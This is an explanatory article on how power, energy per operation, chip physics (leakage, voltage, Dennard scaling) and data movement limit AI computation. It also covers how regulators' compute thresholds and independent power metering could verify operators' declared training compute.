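# Power budgets and energy per operation as limits on large AI deployments

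## Power, energy and operations

AI systems run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), that spend most of their time multiplying and adding numbers. Each of these operations uses a small amount of electrical energy, which leaves the chip as heat. A chip can shed only so much heat, a building can cool only so many chips, and a grid connection can carry only so much power, so the energy used per operation limits how much computation a site can do. Someone who knows how much electricity a site used, and roughly how much each operation takes, can also estimate how many operations the site performed. Researchers have begun to take that estimate seriously because several laws now attach duties to AI models based on the number of operations used to train them.

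### Units

The joule (J) is the standard unit of energy. Power is the rate at which energy flows, and its unit, the watt (W), is one joule per second. Electricity bills use the watt-hour, the energy that one watt delivers in an hour, or 3,600 J. A grid connection limits the power a site can draw. Each computation run there uses a total amount of energy that depends on its average power and how long it takes.

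An operation (op) is one arithmetic step, such as a multiply or an add. AI chips usually do the two together, and by convention a multiply-add counts as two operations. An operation on floating-point numbers (the computer's version of scientific notation) is a FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. Manufacturers often write the rate as "FLOPS", which is easily confused with "FLOPs", the plural of FLOP. The number format is the way bits encode each number. The fp32 format uses 32 bits, fp16 uses 16, and int8 stores whole numbers in 8. Operations on numbers with fewer bits generally use less energy.

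Engineers measure energy per operation in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. One watt supplies one joule, or 10^12 pJ, each second. If each operation uses 1 pJ, one watt can therefore power 10^12 operations per second. This makes 1 pJ per operation equivalent to 10^12 operations per second per watt, and doubling one figure halves the other.

NVIDIA rates the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU that is no longer its newest, at up to 700 W. It lists the chip's fp16 speed as 1,979 teraFLOPS (1,979 × 10^12 FLOP/s), marked with an asterisk. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page explains that the asterisk means "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed halves to about 989 teraFLOPS. Dividing by 700 W gives 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s per watt, the same figure as in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient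 each year* (2024). The inverse is about 0.7 pJ per FLOP.

That figure is theoretical, calculated from the highest speed NVIDIA claims and the highest sustained power the chip allows, and a real workload may not reach either. It also applies only to fp16 arithmetic on the chip's matrix-multiplying circuits. NVIDIA lists 67 teraFLOPS for the H100's ordinary fp32 arithmetic, which runs outside those circuits. At 700 W, that would come to more than 10 pJ per operation on the same chip.

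### Where a chip's power goes

The power draw of a digital chip follows a short formula:

P = αCV²f + P_static

The first term is dynamic power, which is used to switch transistors as they compute. C is the capacitance of the chip's logic, or the charge its wires and transistors hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second. The activity factor α is the fraction of the capacitance that switches in a given cycle. It depends on the data, since a wire that carries the same bit twice in a row does not charge or discharge. Voltage is squared because raising it increases both the charge on each wire and the energy per unit of charge. The second term, P_static, is the power a chip draws even when nothing switches, mostly because current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off.

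Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turn this law into a cost per operation. If a chip completes N operations in each clock cycle, its speed is N × f operations per second. Dividing the dynamic power by that speed leaves

energy per operation = α(C/N)V²

and the clock frequency has dropped out. At a fixed voltage, a faster clock finishes the work sooner and draws more power while doing it, but no single operation gets dearer. A narrower number format helps twice over, because each operation switches less logic and more operations fit into a cycle.

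Chips generally need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so running faster takes more energy per operation. Kimpson and colleagues assume that voltage varies by about 10% either side of its usual value near 1 V, which raises the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5 from the bottom of that range to the top. Chips also draw static power whether or not they are busy, so a slow or half-idle chip uses more static energy per operation.

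### From the chip to the building

NVIDIA's 700 W figure is a thermal design power (TDP), the sustained power that a chip and its cooling are designed to handle. NVIDIA lists it as "configurable", so an operator can set a lower limit.

Utilisation is the number of useful operations a chip did, divided by the most it could have done in the same time. It falls short of 100% because chips wait: for data from memory, for results from other chips, for a failed machine to restart. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) build it into a formula for the computation that goes into training a model:

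operations = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

An annex to the guidelines applies the formula to a language model it calls Model H (European Commission, 2025), whose developer reported using 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 teraFLOPS per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If every chip drew its full 700 W throughout, the run used about 259 megawatt-hours (MWh), or 1.4 pJ per useful FLOP. This is twice the figure implied by the chip's rated power and peak throughput, because the estimate assumes 50% utilisation.

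Chips account for only part of a site's load. IT power is the power that reaches the computing equipment, which includes ordinary processors, storage and network switches as well as GPUs. Cooling and electrical conversion use additional power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.25, for example, a site that draws 100 megawatts (MW) from the grid has 80 MW of IT power. Converting a power reading into operations therefore requires knowing whether it was taken at the site's boundary or at a server rack.

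### Training and inference

A neural network is a long chain of matrix multiplications. The matrix entries, called parameters or weights, start out useless and improve through training. A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the network computes its outputs for a batch of examples. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the same chain to find how a small change in each weight would change the error. The weight update then changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, has only the forward pass.

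In a large language model of the simplest (dense) design, each parameter takes part in about one multiply and one add for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The backward pass takes about twice as many. Training therefore requires about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, an approximation the European Commission also offers to developers. The Commission's Model A, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, requires 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by this formula, or about 15 MWh at the H100's nominal energy per operation. Inference on the same model takes about 7.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, which is negligible for one answer but adds up over billions of answers.

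Training and inference overlap in reinforcement learning. A model produces many attempts at a task through forward passes alone, and the developer then updates the weights based on how the attempts scored. Much of the arithmetic in such a run is therefore inference done for training.

### Operation counts in law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, based federal reporting requirements in the United States on operation counts. Section 4.2(b) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Owners also had to report any computing cluster in one data centre with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. These thresholds applied until the Secretary of Commerce set others. President Trump's administration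 rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

Lawmakers have continued to use the 10^26 threshold. California adopted it in a September 2025 law, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers who train models above the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The European Union's threshold is ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", which carries extra duties,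 and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect these duties.

Performing 10^26 operations on H100s takes about 20 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity at the chip's rated efficiency and about 40 GWh at 50% utilisation. The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second corresponds to about 101,000 H100s running fp16, with a combined TDP of 71 MW. But section 4.2(b) doesn't specify a number format, and the H100 is twice as fast in int8, so half as many chips would reach the same threshold at half the power. The European guidelines resolve this by counting every operation equally, whatever its format. This simplifies the legal count but makes it a less reliable guide to energy use, since two runs with the same count can differ severalfold in the electricity they use.

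Legal and physical counts of operations also differ in what they include. To save memory, developers often have chips discard intermediate results and compute them again later. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of the total, along with test runs and failed experiments, but they must include the forward passes that generated private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. All of this computation uses electricity and adds to a power meter's reading. Kimpson and colleagues therefore count hardware operations, meaning everything the chips execute, separately from the operations an algorithm strictly requires. The Commission also accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%.

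Counting operations is useful even though the worry is about what a model can do, partly because a developer can estimate the count from the plan for a training run, before there is a model to test. The most capable models also take so much computation that a high threshold covers only a few firms, an advantage that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) stresses. And operations need chips, time and electricity, which outsiders can in principle observe.

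A count of operations remains an imperfect stand-in for capability, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations over time. Under the AI Act, the Commission must amend the Act's compute threshold when such improvements make it necessary. American federal policy has taken a different approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order that President Trump signed in June 2026 selects models by their measured ability in cyber operations and relies on companies to take part voluntarily. A count of operations is still hard to avoid in an agreement to limit computation itself.

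### Operator and verifier

All these thresholds depend initially on developers' own reports. Heim and colleagues point out that these reports may be unreliable when firms have growing reasons to distort them, and propose that cloud companies, which rent out the chips, act as a check. They argue that a cloud company could probably use billing records and basic data on hardware use to work out how much computation a customer used and whether it was for training a model or running one. The proposal is weakest where the developer owns its data centre or has close ties to the company that does, which they acknowledge is common among frontier developers. They would apply the same rules to internal use, but the firm doing the checking would then have an interest in the result.

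The operator and the verifier have opposed interests. The operator runs the chips and reports what they did, which is called the declared work. The verifier is an outside party that checks this report, mainly for undeclared compute, the computation that the operator leaves out. The verifier could read on-chip telemetry, which is the power, temperature and load data that a chip reports through its own software. But the operator controls that software and the chip itself, and Kimpson and colleagues judge that the tamper-resistant versions a verifier would need do not yet exist. The verifier could instead use an off-chip meter, a sensor it controls on a power cable or feed. The meter's readings are much harder to forge, but the verifier must still convert its power readings into operations when the operator chooses the number format, the data and the voltage.

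How much does power limit the AI computation that anyone can do, and to what extent can power measurements account for the computation that someone has done?

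## What one operation costs on a digital chip

In the formula for switching energy, α(C/N)V², the term C/N is the capacitance a chip switches for each operation. Some of it lies in the arithmetic circuits and depends on how many bits they handle. The rest lies in the wires and memories that bring numbers to those circuits. Kimpson and colleagues separate the two, which makes the cost of an operation a product of four factors:

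energy per operation ≈ κ × α × C_eff × V²

The number format sets κ, and the operand values (the numbers the chip multiplies) set the activity factor α. C_eff grows with the distance between the arithmetic and the data, because fetching a number from a remote memory switches more wires and buffers. V is again the supply voltage.

At a fixed voltage, the switching energy per operation does not depend on clock frequency. A circuit that uses 1 pJ per operation and completes 1,000 operations per cycle draws 1 W at 1 GHz. At 2 GHz it draws 2 W but finishes in half the time, so the job takes the same switching energy.

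### Arithmetic and data movement

Engineers still often start from the energy figures in Horowitz (2014), *Computing’s Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)*, which are for chips made on a 45 nm process that leading chips stopped using long ago. Adding two 8-bit integers took 0.03 pJ, a 32-bit floating-point multiplication took 3.7 pJ, and reading a large on-chip memory took about 100 pJ. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives Horowitz's range for fetching 64 bits from external memory as 1,300 to 2,600 pJ. Even at the low end of that range, one fetch took as much energy as about 40,000 8-bit additions, though it returned only eight 8-bit numbers.

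Newer processes have widened the gap between the energy used for arithmetic and for external memory access. Google engineers updated the figures to 7 nm in 2021, and *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) summarises the change. The energy for arithmetic fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3, and the energy for reads from small on-chip memories fell by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4. The energy to drive a given length of wire fell by less than half, and the energy to access conventional external memory did not fall. The 32-bit multiplication now took 1.31 pJ, while a fetch from external memory still took 1,300 pJ.

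Manohararajah and Thangarasa also give a figure for the 5 nm class. They laid out a circuit for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and simulated every gate on data from a real model. A multiply-add took 0.246 pJ, or about 0.12 pJ per operation. They work for Exstill, a start-up designing a chip that keeps a whole model next to its arithmetic, so a low figure for arithmetic supports their case. The figure also comes from a simulation and excludes the energy used to move data.

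Most large AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies in the same package as the processor, which shortens the distance data travels. Published figures for HBM's energy use differ by about a factor of two. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3E. Its own energy model assigns 0.18 pJ per bit to opening a row of memory cells, 0.2 pJ to each millimetre across a die and 0.148 pJ to each layer of the stack. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026), which bases its model on tests of real HBM2 chips, implies about 6.7 pJ per bit for HBM3E at the highest speed modelled. For the newer HBM4, it shows energy per bit rising slightly with speed at the same voltages, from 6.24 pJ at 4.8 gigabits per second per pin to 6.73 pJ at 8.0.

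After a bit leaves the memory, it still has to cross the processor. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) puts the full trip at 13.1 pJ per bit on NVIDIA's A100, the data-centre GPU that preceded the H100. The memory uses 4.6 pJ of that and the path on the chip uses 8.5 pJ. The paper estimates 18.5 pJ for GDDR7, a memory that sits on the circuit board, and 24.0 pJ for low-power memory reached through a switch. Both offer more capacity than HBM but use more energy per bit. Sending a bit from one GPU to another takes 8 pJ on the link alone.

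Their full price list for the A100, at a clock of 1,410 MHz, comes mostly from published microbenchmarks, small programs that exercise one part of a chip at a time:

| Event on an A100 | Energy |
|---|---|
| fp16 operation, matrix circuits | 0.70 pJ |
| fp16 operation on filler zeros, matrix circuits | 0.37 pJ |
| fp16 operation, general-purpose (vector) circuits | 13.0 pJ |
| One byte, memory inside a core | 12.7 pJ |
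| One byte, L2 cache (shared by the whole chip) | 37.7 pJ |
| One byte, HBM | 104.9 pJ |
| One byte, link to another GPU | 64 pJ |

Karfakis and colleagues predict the energy of a run by counting how often each event happens, multiplying each count by the energy that event uses, and adding static power over the length of the run. Across 186 training and inference runs on A100s, the average error was between 3.0% and 6.8%, depending on the type of run, even though they fitted none of the per-event energies to language models. This is good evidence that the energy of a large computation is a sum of small, separately known amounts. Running time is a much poorer predictor, since some runs that took the same time to within 10% differed by a factor of up to 6.6 in energy per GPU.

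An fp16 operation takes 18 times as much energy in the vector circuits as in the matrix circuits. Most of that difference is overhead. According to Jouppi's (2025) talk on Google's TPUs, *Architectures for the AI Era*, control logic and reads from registers and local memory take much more energy in an ordinary processor than the arithmetic itself. The TPU reduces this overhead with a systolic array, a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. Each number the chip fetches is used more than 100 times, and overhead per operation falls more than tenfold. NVIDIA's matrix circuits save energy similarly, by starting a whole block of multiplications with one instruction.

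### Sixty combinations on one A100

Kimpson and colleagues tested how much these factors can change the energy per operation on a real GPU. They used one A100 to multiply two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices, which always takes 2 × 2,048³ operations, or about 17 billion. They ran this job in fp32, fp16, int8, bf16 (16 bits with a wider range than fp16) and tf32 (a shortened fp32 that the matrix circuits can handle), with the data coming from either the L2 cache or HBM.

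They also filled the matrices with six patterns of values:

- zeros throughout
- only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3
- random values with every other column set to zero
- random values spread evenly between −1 and 1
- random values from a bell curve, as a stand-in for a real model's data
- two opposite bit patterns, 0101… and 1010…, alternating so that every bit of the input flips at every step

For each of the 60 combinations, the multiplication ran back to back for about 1.5 seconds, several times over. The energy per operation is the energy recorded by the card's own counter divided by the number of operations.

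Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 pJ for int8 with zeros to 19.5 pJ for fp32 with alternating bits, almost 25 times as much. Kimpson and colleagues varied each factor while holding the other two fixed, and took the median ratio between the highest and lowest energy. This ratio was 13.5 for format, 1.88 for operand values and 1.04 for location. The product of these ratios is 26.5, close to the roughly 25-fold difference observed, so the factors act nearly independently.

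Only part of the format factor of 13.5 comes from the number of bits. On an A100, fp32 runs in the general-purpose circuits, at a peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second. The other four formats run in the matrix circuits, where even tf32 reaches 156 trillion. The most efficient fp16 combination used 1.10 pJ per operation, only 1.4 times as much as the most efficient int8 combination. Most of the format factor therefore comes from running fp32 outside the matrix circuits. The slow rate also inflates the fp32 figure because the card's idle draw is spread over fewer operations per second. Kimpson and colleagues measured at least 63 W with no work running, which adds about 3 pJ to every operation at fp32's peak rate.

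In a separate fp16 test, alternating patterns used roughly as much energy as random numbers, even though they flip every input bit, about twice as many as random numbers do. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how its matrix circuits encode numbers internally, so an input designed to flip every bit may not produce the most switching inside them. The test gave a range of 1.83 across the six patterns. The card ran the lower-energy patterns at a slightly higher clock, and so probably a higher voltage, which would have narrowed the gap. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) found the effect on newer chips too, with differences of up to 100 W between constant and random data on the H100 and H200, both rated at 700 W.

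The experiment could not test the effect of voltage. The computing cluster did not let users fix the clock, and the card's power management kept it between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz throughout, so the voltage could vary only slightly. Kimpson and colleagues instead assume a factor of 1.5 for voltage, based on general device physics. If that assumption holds, the full range is nearer 40-fold than 25-fold. Karfakis and colleagues provide some indirect support. They scaled their energy-per-operation figures for the A100 by the square of the voltage to predict runs at 1,065 MHz, and their average errors on a single GPU were 3.4% for inference and 4.4% for training.

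Repeat measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2% to 3% for the highest and lowest costs. However, all the measurements come from one GPU model, and NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for that model's energy counter.

### Reuse of data

Reading a byte from HBM takes 150 times as much energy as an fp16 operation in the matrix circuits. The location factor is still only 1.04 because a matrix multiplication uses each byte many times.

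For the nearby case, Kimpson and colleagues used the same pair of matrices every time. In fp16 the pair takes up about 17 megabytes (MB) and fits in the A100's 40 MB L2 cache. For the distant case they rotated through eight pairs, so that each pair had dropped out of the cache before its turn came round again and the chip had to read it from HBM. Either way, the job performs 17 billion operations on 17 MB of input, or about 1,000 operations per byte. Spread over that many operations, the 105 pJ for a byte from HBM comes to 0.1 pJ each. The fp16 operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ in total, so the longer trip should add 5% to 9%, not far from the measured 4% across all formats. (In fp32 and tf32 a pair fills 34 MB and barely fits in the cache, which blurs the comparison.)

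A job is compute-bound when its speed is limited by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. Training is mostly compute-bound, as is the first stage of inference, when the model processes the user's whole prompt at once.

When a model generates an answer, it produces one token at a time and needs every weight for each token. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiply-add (two operations), so the chip performs one operation per byte instead of 1,000. The arithmetic still uses 0.70 pJ per operation, but the data movement now uses 105 pJ. This kind of generation is memory-bound. Kimpson and colleagues expect location to vary more between workloads than any other factor.

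### The energy of one token

The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip advances several users' answers together, reading each weight once and applying it to all of them. The batch size is the number of answers in progress. The model also stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token in a conversation. Each conversation has its own KV cache, unlike the shared weights, and the model reads it again for each new token.

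Take a dense model with 8 billion parameters in 16-bit format on an A100, at Karfakis and colleagues' prices. Suppose each conversation is 1,000 tokens long and each of those tokens takes up 128 kilobytes of cache. (For the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, Manohararajah and Thangarasa calculate 112 kibibytes.) One new token then requires:

- **Arithmetic:** 2 × 8 billion operations at 0.70 pJ, or 11 millijoules (mJ).
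- **Reading the weights:** 16 gigabytes (GB) at 105 pJ per byte, or 1,680 mJ, divided by the batch size.
- **Reading the KV cache:** 128 MB at 105 pJ per byte, or 13 mJ.

| Energy per token | Batch size 1 | Batch size 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 11 mJ | 11 mJ |
| Weights from HBM | 1,680 mJ | 26 mJ |
| KV cache from HBM | 13 mJ | 13 mJ |
| Total | about 1,700 mJ | about 51 mJ |

Arithmetic accounts for less than 1% of the total energy with a single user and about a fifth with 64 users. Going from one user to 64 cuts the energy per token by a factor of 33, and the energy per useful operation falls from 107 pJ to about 3 pJ. Batch size alone therefore changes the energy per operation more than all the formats, values and locations in the A100 experiment combined.

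Batching saves less energy in long conversations, because the chip has to read each user's entire cache no matter how many users share the chip. At 4,000 tokens, reading the cache takes 54 mJ per token, more than the weights and arithmetic combined at batch size 64, and batching cuts energy per token by a factor of 19 instead of 33. At 16,000 tokens, 64 conversations would need about 131 GB of cache, more than the 80 GB of memory on the larger version of the A100.

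These totals are too low, especially for small batches. Moving the weights through the L2 cache adds another 600 mJ at batch size 1. The matrix circuits also work on blocks of fixed size, so when a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as it needed. At 0.37 pJ per wasted operation, that adds up to 370 mJ per token. Padding and the on-chip traffic it causes accounted for up to 20.5% of the switching energy in their tests.

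Static power adds to these sums, but they are still of the right order of magnitude. For Qwen 3 32B at batch size 128, they give about 0.1 J per token before the cache and static power are included. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 0.209 J per token on a B200, a newer GPU.

Batching saves less in practice than the example suggests. Chung and colleagues report three- to fivefold energy reductions from larger batches. Manohararajah and Thangarasa saw energy per token fall by a factor of 2.9 when going from one user to sixteen, for a small model with 16,000-token conversations on NVIDIA's B300. At sixteen users, most of the time per token was spent reading KV caches, which users in a batch cannot share.

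Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 can increase energy use at small batch sizes, even though it halves the bytes a memory-bound job has to read. Chung and colleagues compared FP8 and bf16 versions of the same models. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, FP8 used more energy in all seven comparisons, by a median of 30%. The chip had to perform extra operations to convert numbers between formats, and the small batches left its faster FP8 circuits underused. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, FP8 used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11%.

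## How leakage, voltage and heat limit a chip

Halving a chip's supply voltage cuts the switching energy of each operation to a quarter. Chip makers saved energy by lowering voltages for decades, but they nearly stopped in the mid-2000s because a transistor that works well at a low voltage also leaks more current when it is off.

### Where the current leaks

A transistor is a switch. Current runs from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. The voltage on a third terminal, the gate, controls the flow. A thin insulator separates the gate from the channel. When the transistor is off, an energy barrier in the channel blocks electrons. But heat gives electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross. Some also tunnel through the insulator under the gate.

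The height of the barrier depends on the threshold voltage (V_th), the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. The number of electrons that can cross falls exponentially with that height, so the leakage current follows

I_leak ∝ 10^(−V_th/S)

where S is the change in gate voltage that changes the current tenfold. In an ideal transistor S is 60 millivolts (mV) at 27 °C. Lowering the threshold from 0.36 V to 0.30 V therefore multiplies the leakage by ten, and lowering it to 0.24 V multiplies it by a hundred.

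S also grows in proportion to absolute temperature, reaching about 74 mV at 100 °C. With a threshold of 0.3 V, leakage at 27 °C is 100,000 times smaller than the current at the threshold. At 100 °C it is only 10,000 times smaller, so leakage doubles about every 22 °C. The threshold also falls slightly as the chip warms, which makes leakage rise even faster.

Leakage heats the chip, and a hotter chip leaks more. Suppose a chip spends 600 W on switching, its coolant is at 30 °C, and its leakage is 50 W at 60 °C and doubles with every 22 °C rise. If the chip warms by 0.05 °C above the coolant for each watt, its temperature settles near 63 °C, with 54 W of leakage. If it warms by 0.1 °C per watt, there is no temperature at which the cooling removes heat as fast as the chip produces it, so the chip gets hotter until its power management lowers the clock or shuts it down.

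In the early 2000s, the semiconductor industry's roadmap projected that leakage power would exceed switching power by the end of the decade. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, trace the growth of leakage from about 0.01% of switching power in chips with 1-micrometre features to roughly 10% at 100 nanometres (nm). If each of the 80 billion transistors in an H100 leaked the 10 nanoamperes they cite for flat transistors, the chip would leak 520 W. The FinFET, which chip makers adopted in the 2010s, limits leakage by changing the transistor's shape. Its channel stands up as a fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it, which gives the gate much firmer control of the channel.

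Using a FinFET figure from the literature, Ho and colleagues estimate that the same 80 billion transistors leak only 0.01 W. A real GPU surely leaks far more, since fast circuits need transistors with lower threshold voltages, which leak more.

### Dennard scaling and dark silicon

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink by the same factor. With a factor of 1.4, roughly one generation of chips, twice as many transistors fit on the same area, and each has 1.4 times less capacitance and can switch 1.4 times faster. The voltage is also 1.4 times lower, which halves its square. These changes cancel, so the chip has twice the transistors and a faster clock but gives off no more heat.

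| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays, clock rises | Voltage and clock stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Voltage squared | ÷ 2 | same | same |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | same |
| Power per area | same | × 2 | × 1.4 |

Dennard scaling requires a transistor's threshold voltage to fall along with its supply voltage, because the transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Dennard could ignore leakage because it was tiny in 1974. But cutting a threshold of 0.4 V by a factor of 1.4 lowers it by more than 110 mV and raises leakage nearly 100-fold. By the mid-2000s chip makers could no longer tolerate such increases. Supply voltages stayed near 1 V and have since fallen only to about 0.7 V, and clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz. Ho and colleagues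 cite estimates that the energy efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years afterwards.

Transistors kept shrinking. With voltage and clock speed both fixed, power per area still rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation. After four generations, a chip has 16 times the transistors but can switch only about a quarter of them at full speed at once without exceeding the original power per area. Engineers call the rest dark silicon.

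AI chips use the surplus for specialised circuits. During a large matrix multiplication, a GPU leaves most of its ordinary fp32 circuits idle and uses the power for its more efficient matrix circuits. NVIDIA also changes the mix of circuits between generations. According to data from Epoch AI, peak int8 speed fell from 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on the B200 to 1.6 × 10^14 on its successor, Blackwell Ultra, whose main gains are in 4-bit arithmetic.

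Stopping an idle circuit's clock ends its switching but not its leakage. Power gating uses a large transistor between the circuit and its power line to cut off the supply. The circuit then loses whatever it was storing and takes time and energy to wake, so gating is only worthwhile for blocks that will stay idle for a while.

During heavy arithmetic, a power limit also forces a chip to run at a lower clock speed than its circuits can reach. Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, profiled an H200, the H100's successor with faster memory, under a 600 W limit. Light tasks ran close to the top clock speed of 1.98 GHz, but the matrix multiplications that process a prompt ran at 1.5 to 1.6 GHz.

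Better cooling also eases the heat limit. In a modern AI data centre, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates, picks up the servers' heat and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026). Liquid carries heat away from a small area much better than air does, so the chip warms less per watt and leaks less. The H100, for example, gives off 700 W from a package whose main die measures 814 mm², or about 86 W per square centimetre of die.

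### The voltage of least energy

If leakage were zero, the lowest voltage at which a chip still worked would always give the cheapest operations. Leakage puts the cheapest point higher. For one operation,

E(V) = C_s V² + V × I_leak × t(V)

where C_s is the capacitance that the operation switches and t(V) is the time it takes. As the voltage falls, the first term shrinks with its square. The second term grows, because slower transistors take longer over each operation and leak throughout. Above the threshold the slowdown is moderate. Below it, t(V) rises exponentially and leakage takes over.

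A hypothetical circuit uses 1 pJ per operation at 0.7 V, including 0.05 pJ of leakage, and its transistors have a threshold voltage of 0.3 V. The speeds below come from a standard formula for transistor current. Switching energy scales with V², and leakage energy with V divided by the speed.

| Supply voltage | Speed | Switching | Leakage | Total per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | 100% | 0.95 pJ | 0.05 pJ | 1.00 pJ |
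| 0.6 V | 66% | 0.70 pJ | 0.07 pJ | 0.76 pJ |
| 0.5 V | 36% | 0.48 pJ | 0.10 pJ | 0.58 pJ |
| 0.4 V | 14% | 0.31 pJ | 0.21 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
| 0.3 V | 2.7% | 0.17 pJ | 0.79 pJ | 0.97 pJ |

An operation uses the least energy near 0.42 V, about half as much as at 0.7 V, but takes about six times as long. With a tenth of the leakage, the minimum energy would fall to about 0.26 pJ, at about 0.3 V and less than 3% of full speed.

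Published figures for real circuits are similar. Ho and colleagues cite simulations in which a 16-by-16-bit multiplier uses the least energy at around 0.2 V. They also cite an analysis that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 V, because a transistor also needs enough current to switch at a useful speed. The theoretical minimum for switching at all is 36 mV at room temperature. At that voltage, a transistor passes only about four times as much current when on as when off, and this ratio is too low for complex logic to work reliably.

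Commercial AI chips run well above the least-energy voltage because the chips cost much more than their electricity. Ho and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for an H100 in August 2023 and about $3,000 for the electricity to run it at full power for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At the speeds in the table, an operator running such chips at 0.4 V would have to buy at least six more to match one chip at 0.7 V, and would save about $1,500 on electricity.

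### Power caps and clock limits on GPUs

Operators rarely set a GPU's voltage directly, but they can control it indirectly in two ways. A power cap sets a limit in watts, and the GPU lowers its clock and voltage whenever its draw would exceed that limit. A clock limit sets the highest frequency of the processor cores and leaves the memory at full speed.

Power caps work best on heavy arithmetic. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, cited in the previous section, tested 16 H100s and 16 H200s at caps from 200 W to 700 W. On large 64-bit matrix multiplications, raising the cap from 200 W to 400 W greatly increased speed, but from 500 W upwards, each extra 100 W added only about 10%. Going from 500 W to 700 W therefore took 40% more power for about 21% more speed, or about 16% more energy per operation.

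The H100 and H200 have the same processor cores, but the H200 was slightly slower at equal power caps. Its memory drew up to 220 W, compared with 120 W on the H100, which left less power for arithmetic. On a memory-bound test under a 200 W cap, the H200 drew about 250 W even with its cores at their slowest clock, so a software cap does not guarantee that a chip will stay within its limit.

In older tests on language models, power caps commonly cut energy use by a fifth to a third. A review, *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), cites one test in which lowering an A100's cap from 250 W to 175 W cut inference energy by 23%, and lowering it to 150 W cut energy by about a third, with longer running times. In another test, caps cut energy use by 22% to 24% on the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA and slowed it by 5% to 8%.

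Power caps do much less when a model writes out an answer one token at a time, because this memory-bound work draws little power. Ma and colleagues ran five models of about 4 billion parameters on an H200. With one user and 1,000 tokens of output, the three models whose power draw they list stayed between 150 W and 215 W, whether the cap was 280 W or 700 W, and speed varied by less than 2%. Limiting the clock instead saved 20% to 32% of the energy for outputs of up to 4,000 tokens, mostly with a speed loss of about 1% or less.

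Running the clock five times slower reduced power only by a factor of about 1.5, because memory power and leakage do not scale with the core clock. Part of the slack also came from the test software, which left the GPU idle for more than half the time between tasks, so a server with tighter scheduling would probably gain less. The power caps did slow the GPU when a large batch ran for a long time. Some models then drew close to 700 W, and a 280 W cap cut their speed by up to 44%.

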